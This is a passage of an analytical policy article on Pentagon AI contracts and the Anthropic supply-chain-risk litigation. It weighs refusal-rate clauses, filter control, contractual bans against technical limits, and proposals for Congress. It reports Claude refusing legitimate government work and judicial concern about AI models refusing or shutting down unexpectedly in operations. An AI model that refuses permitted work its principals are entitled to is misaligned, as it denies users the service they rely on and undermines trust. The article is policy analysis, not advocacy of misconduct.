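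A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts.

When The Intercept asked about the clause, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

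Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, then suggested the document might be a draft, and spoke of "stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised to explain fully how it came to be released, but stopped answering The Intercept's questions. Days later, the government's lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but could not say when.

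OpenAI denied the story through a spokesman, Nate Evans, who said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the wording in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said more narrowly that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if a version no longer in force had contained it.

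OpenAI is probably right about the phrase. Evans would have taken a large risk by issuing a false denial, because the government had promised to release the document that could disprove it. The paper signed on 6 February could also refer to a later text with the same number. However, nobody outside OpenAI and the government has seen that text, and the government's lawyer at first confirmed the version with the clause. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but everything under it is blacked out. So the work on these models seems to have continued, perhaps with different wording about refusals.

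The Pentagon's request is well established, since OpenAI acknowledges it, but what the Pentagon wanted is less certain. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that the model should not refuse ordinary military work. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT would not help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a model that did the same would be of little use to an air force planner.

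A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Suppose a military model declines 200 of 10,000 requests, and 190 of those 200 are legitimate. Retraining the model to accept those 190 would be reasonable. But a target for the overall rate counts all 200 refusals equally, so it would give OpenAI a reason to remove the ten good refusals too.

OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It could keep that promise and still supply a model specially trained to refuse much less than the public version. The company also says it is unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance, but does not list them.

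### Google and xAI

Accounts differ on how far Google must reportedly go in helping to change its safety filters. 9to5Google quotes a requirement to "assist in adjusting" them, though the wording may be The Information's rather than the contract's. Alex Turner went slightly further in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that Google "commits to modify safety filters". If Google only has to assist, it might be able to dispute whether a particular change is safe, but its position would be weak because it reportedly cannot veto lawful decisions.

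The reported wording covers settings and filters but does not mention retraining. Engineers can loosen a filter without changing the model, but trained refusals are part of the model, so Gemini might still refuse some requests even if Google switched off every filter. Whether the Pentagon could require Google to train a more compliant version depends on unreported terms.

Axios reported that Google's contract was more permissive than OpenAI's, but the comparison is uneven because OpenAI described its own contract to critics, while an unnamed source described Google's.

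Much less is known about what Google can see. Google said in a statement quoted by Engadget that it provides its models with "industry-standard practices and terms". Ordinary cloud contracts usually let the supplier investigate suspected abuse and suspend a customer who breaks the rules. If the classified agreement kept those powers, Google would have more leverage than the leaked phrases suggest. But Google could hardly use those powers if Turner is right that the military's requests probably never leave servers inside a closed cluster.

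No wording from xAI's agreement on these points has leaked, and nobody has reported who can change Grok's filters on the classified network, whether xAI can read any prompts, whether it has staff on site or on what grounds it could end the contract. In a letter about Grok, Senator Warren wrote that it was unclear what assurances xAI had given the Pentagon about security safeguards, data handling and safety controls, or whether the Pentagon had evaluated them before reportedly giving Grok access to classified systems. In July, Warren was still asking how xAI's February terms differed from those announced in May.

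xAI may have good access to the system, since the lack of information does not show that it has none. But it has not publicly named any military use that it would refuse, so it is unclear what violations its staff would be looking for.

| Company | Who controls the filters | What the company can see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its removal | Anthropic trained the model but could not change it after deployment | No prompts or risk scores | Court findings |
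| OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own account | Enough to verify its red lines, by its own account | Company statements; the oversight section is redacted |
| Google | Google must reportedly help to adjust them on request | Unknown | Press reports of the terms |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | No published or leaked terms |

### What a right to terminate is worth

OpenAI says that, "as with any contract", it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms, but it would first have to discover the violation. Asking questions can be risky, since Anthropic's inquiry about the Maduro raid became part of the government's case against it.

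OpenAI would then have to show that the use breached the agreement. Most of its February clauses forbid only what some other rule forbids, so OpenAI would need to know what the military did and why government lawyers thought it was legal. Both are likely to be classified. If the dispute reached court, the government could try to withhold the evidence as a state secret.

Terminating an agreement also does not by itself switch off a deployed model. Anthropic could not have shut down a deployed Claude model even if it had cancelled every agreement. OpenAI might be able to cut off access if it does run part of the system, but it has not said that it could. Standard federal procurement contracts generally require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is resolved. OpenAI's prototype award is an "other transaction agreement", to which the standard clauses do not automatically apply, so OpenAI's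 duties may differ.

A supplier's threat to terminate its contract is strongest when the customer has no substitute. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than six months, so losing a supplier can still be disruptive. But the Pentagon now has agreements with several companies that offer models for classified work, and it could move much of OpenAI's work to them. A supplier thinking of leaving would also have to consider that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, according to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case.

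OpenAI's right to leave its contract over a violation would be most useful if the violation became public through a leak, a court case or an inspector general's report. OpenAI could then leave without breaking its own promises. Google might not be able to do the same if its contract says only that the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini in that way.

OpenAI also mentions a Pentagon working group that will bring together AI companies, cloud providers and military officials. It expects the group to discuss privacy and new capabilities, and does not suggest that the group could investigate a complaint.

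### A filter without a ban, or a ban without a filter

Anthropic clearly prohibited two uses but had no technical means of enforcing those bans on the Pentagon. OpenAI says it has such means, but its published contract does not clearly ban lawful uses of its models in autonomous weapons.

The best argument for relying on technical limits is that they do not depend on the customer's honesty. A model that refuses a request does so immediately, even if the officer has never read the contract and a government lawyer has approved the work. Refusals trained into the model also work on a network the supplier cannot see. Claude's refusals of legitimate government work show that such limits can affect government users, although those refusals were not a success.

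Amodei's objection does apply to the two disputed uses, however, because the model often lacks the context to recognise a violation. Technical limits work much better for requests that are dangerous in almost any context, such as a request for instructions for making a biological weapon.

A company can also loosen its filters. OpenAI's "full discretion" allows it to do so under pressure from a large customer, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. If OpenAI instead blocked a lawful use, the Pentagon could complain that it was not getting what it had paid for, because the contract permits "all lawful purposes". The D.C. Circuit also cited Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the support for excluding Anthropic, so a supplier that relies on refusals could be excluded too.

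The case for a contractual ban is that contracting officers and military lawyers read the terms, and many officials will not approve a project that plainly violates them, even if the supplier would never find out. A ban also gives a whistleblower or an inspector general a definite rule to cite. It applies however the user words the prompt, and it covers projects that a filter would never recognise.

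The Pentagon's conduct supports this argument, because its fight over Anthropic's two prohibitions is hard to explain if unenforceable promises are worthless. It spent months trying to remove the prohibitions when it could have accepted them and ignored them in secret. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", so he apparently expected the military to follow them. The fight does not prove that the bans would have worked, because the Pentagon had other reasons to object, including the precedent and the fear that Anthropic would interfere during an operation.

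For mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, a clear ban without technical enforcement probably protects people more than a filter without a ban. This assumes that officials generally keep written commitments. An official willing to break the contract in secret could also disguise the work in the prompts, and neither a ban nor a filter would reliably stop that. An inspector with clearance and access to records such as Claude Gov's risk scores would be more likely to notice, but none of the companies' known terms provide for one.

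## What the courts decided about refusal, and what Congress could do

A written ban has little effect if the supplier cannot risk insisting on it. When Anthropic insisted on its two bans, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. A judge in California set aside one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but they disagreed about whether it may also treat the company's refusal as a danger to national security.

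### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the older law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it was concerned that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used to command troops. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements".

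The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the heads of federal agencies exclude information technology suppliers, and it defines the risk more broadly.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
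| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under section 4713. The California case was wider because it also covered President Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

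### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended all these measures on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because neither side disputed the main facts.

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a technology supplier "does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms. The government argued that a company so hostile in public might secretly poison a future model. Lin saw no evidence of this, and noted that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers, with Anthropic's help.

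The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth also had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical notices he sent did not discuss any.

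On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had applied for two years before anyone called them a security risk, and officials first raised the designation after the dispute became public. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

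Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Advance notice could have made a difference, because Anthropic would have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could access deployed models.

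The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

Thayer, who had supported the government in court, agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but objected that she had discounted what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on. Her ruling does leave the Pentagon a remedy, because she stressed that it could end its contracts with Anthropic and choose any other supplier.

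### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. In an explanation quoted by the trade news site MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, and sided with the government.

In September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training restrictions into it, and that those restrictions deny the user the product's function when Claude declines a task. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*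 (2026).

Anthropic argued that it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This argument is better than Michael's original warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, because the Pentagon will need newer models and its tests of each one cannot cover every order an officer might give. Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

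When considering milder alternatives, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. That reason is practical, but it would justify fully excluding almost any widely used product.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The judges concluded that any earlier error had made no difference and that the need for speed justified acting before giving notice. The urgency is hard to see, since the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for six months and Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation. The later chance to respond was also worth less than an earlier one, because Hegseth had already announced that his decision was "final".

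The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but it found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. An extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives the timeline behind this finding. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's long essay in January, and it acted only when he refused the Pentagon's term. The majority read Hegseth's angry post as a complaint about that refusal.

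### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not decide the free-speech question. She thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The statute lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often interpret a general word by the words listed with it. Read that way, the law covers subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

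The history of the two laws gives the majority's reading some support. Congress already had a statute about adversaries when it wrote section 4713, but it chose "any person" instead, and courts usually assume that such changes are deliberate. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats.

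Henderson's reading seems better. "Any person" widens the group of people who can pose a risk, but it does not define what they must do to pose one. If an openly disclosed design limit counts as manipulation, a drone maker manipulates its aircraft by programming them to avoid airports. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the drone maker was necessary for national security, but the majority showed how readily a court may accept such a finding.

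According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk being "designated a national security threat" itself.

### A contract dispute or a punishment?

The two rulings do not formally conflict on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the two courts looked at mostly the same events and found different motives.

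The timeline fits both explanations. The majority pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, but the Pentagon had also tolerated the restrictions for years. In the last week of February, Anthropic both refused the Pentagon's term and made its refusal public.

In an email on 4 March, Michael called the two sides "very close". The email supports each court on a different point. It suggests that the Pentagon mainly wanted a contract, as Katsas concluded. It also suggests that Michael did not really regard Anthropic as a potential saboteur, as Lin found, because officials would be unlikely to rush to sign a contract with one.

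In California, the government weakened its own position by telling Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been excluded even if it had signed on 27 February. If so, its refusal of a contract term cannot fully explain the exclusion. The government could answer that signing would have restored some trust, but its case would then depend on how Anthropic had behaved in the dispute, including in public.

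The courts were also reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, while Lin also considered the government-wide ban. Removing Claude from the Treasury doesn't address a commander's worry that it might refuse in battle, so the wider ban is much stronger evidence of punishment. Hegseth may have excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon mainly over the contract, and he and Trump may have added the broader measures to make an example of the company.

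### What other suppliers risk by refusing

A supplier that refuses a Pentagon demand can lose its contract under either ruling. It can also lose work with other defence contractors under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, because section 4713 lets the Pentagon bar them from using the supplier's products on Pentagon contracts. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters.

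Anthropic survived this comfortably. In November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. But Lin's orders had protected it from the harshest measures since March, so its success does not show that a company could withstand the full set. A startup that depended on defence work might not survive even the narrower exclusion.

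A supplier remains at risk even after the Pentagon agrees to its limits. Anthropic's two prohibitions were in terms that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted, and the Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic remove them. It could demand the same of OpenAI's March wording on surveillance. If OpenAI refused, the September ruling would give Hegseth a precedent for excluding it.

The ruling may also put technical limits at greater legal risk than contractual ones. A usage policy does not change how a model works, so a supplier with only a contractual ban could argue that it had not manipulated anything. Trained refusals and filters fit the majority's definition much better. By the majority's reasoning, OpenAI's models could pose the same statutory risk, especially if the company has as much control over its filters as it says.

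The Pentagon is unlikely to designate a supplier it is happy with, so in practice the risk of designation depends on a company's relations with whoever is secretary, which makes it hard to plan for. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, complains of this uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), but contractors that took no side face the same problem.

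### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the wider warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

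The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expected it to grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, but the split between the judges and the conflict with Lin also make a rehearing more likely. If the full court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The government's appeal against Lin's March order is at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling stands, the two appeals courts will disagree on the constitutional questions. The Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts.

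For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its commercial dealings with defence contractors.

### What Congress could find out

Anthropic's lawsuits concern a supplier's right to refuse. Even a complete victory would not prohibit mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could still buy from a company that allowed both. Congress could prohibit both uses for every supplier.

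Members of Congress have so far mostly asked questions. In March, Senator Warren wrote about the security of Grok and the assurances xAI had given. In July, she asked Hegseth and the suppliers for the terms of the classified-network agreements. The public still has only fragments of those terms, though she may have learned more privately. A letter from one senator has no legal force, and Warren's party was in the minority.

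That will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after winning the November midterms. Their committees will be able to call hearings, issue subpoenas and examine classified contracts in closed session, all without the president's approval. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale says it expects hearings and subpoenas. Committees could find out whether anyone signed OpenAI's amendment, what its "System Oversight" section contains and whether Google's agreement includes an enforceable usage policy.

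### Writing the two limits into law

If Congress banned a use, existing contracts for "any lawful use" would no longer permit it. The ban would apply equally to Grok, Gemini and an open model running on the Pentagon's own computers. It would also answer Michael's objection that private companies should not set military rules, since elected legislators would be setting them.

On surveillance, lawmakers have concentrated on how agencies obtain data. A proposal to require a warrant before agencies buy data from brokers failed to pass this year, and a narrower Senate bill was still pending in the summer. Either would help, but an agency could still run a model over records it already held. Congress would have to regulate the analysis as well to cover the use that worried Anthropic, for example by requiring individual suspicion before an agency builds a profile of an American from bulk data. Such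 a law would need an exception for names that turn up by chance in foreign intelligence, and a rule against searching for those names later.

Congress could start on weapons by turning Directive 3000.09 into law. A defence secretary could then not rewrite its testing and review requirements, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, because it can waive only non-statutory rules. But the directive permits autonomous weapons, so this would not reproduce Anthropic's ban. A stricter law could require a person to approve each target, with an exception for defence against incoming missiles and drones.

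The House committee's more modest proposal would extend the directive to mission planning, so software that recommends targets would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgement. This could help with hurried approvals, which none of the companies' terms address, but it would not set how long an officer must spend on each target.

Detailed laws about fast-changing technology can become outdated, and Congress is slow to correct them. A rule written for today's unreliable models might one day stop the military from using a system that makes fewer mistakes than people. Congress could give such a rule an expiry date, so that legislators would have to look at the evidence again.

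Congress could separately protect suppliers that refuse. It could replace "any person" in section 4713 with "an adversary", or state that openly disclosed restrictions are not manipulation. The Pentagon could still exclude saboteurs and buy elsewhere. Either change would restore a company's ability to refuse, but would not protect anyone from what a supplier agrees to do.

Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but noted the same obstacle. Supporters might do best to attach the limits to the annual defence authorisation act, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump would probably resist protection for suppliers, since in June he ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict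 the government's use of AI. He would find it more awkward to oppose a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, because the Pentagon says such surveillance is already illegal.
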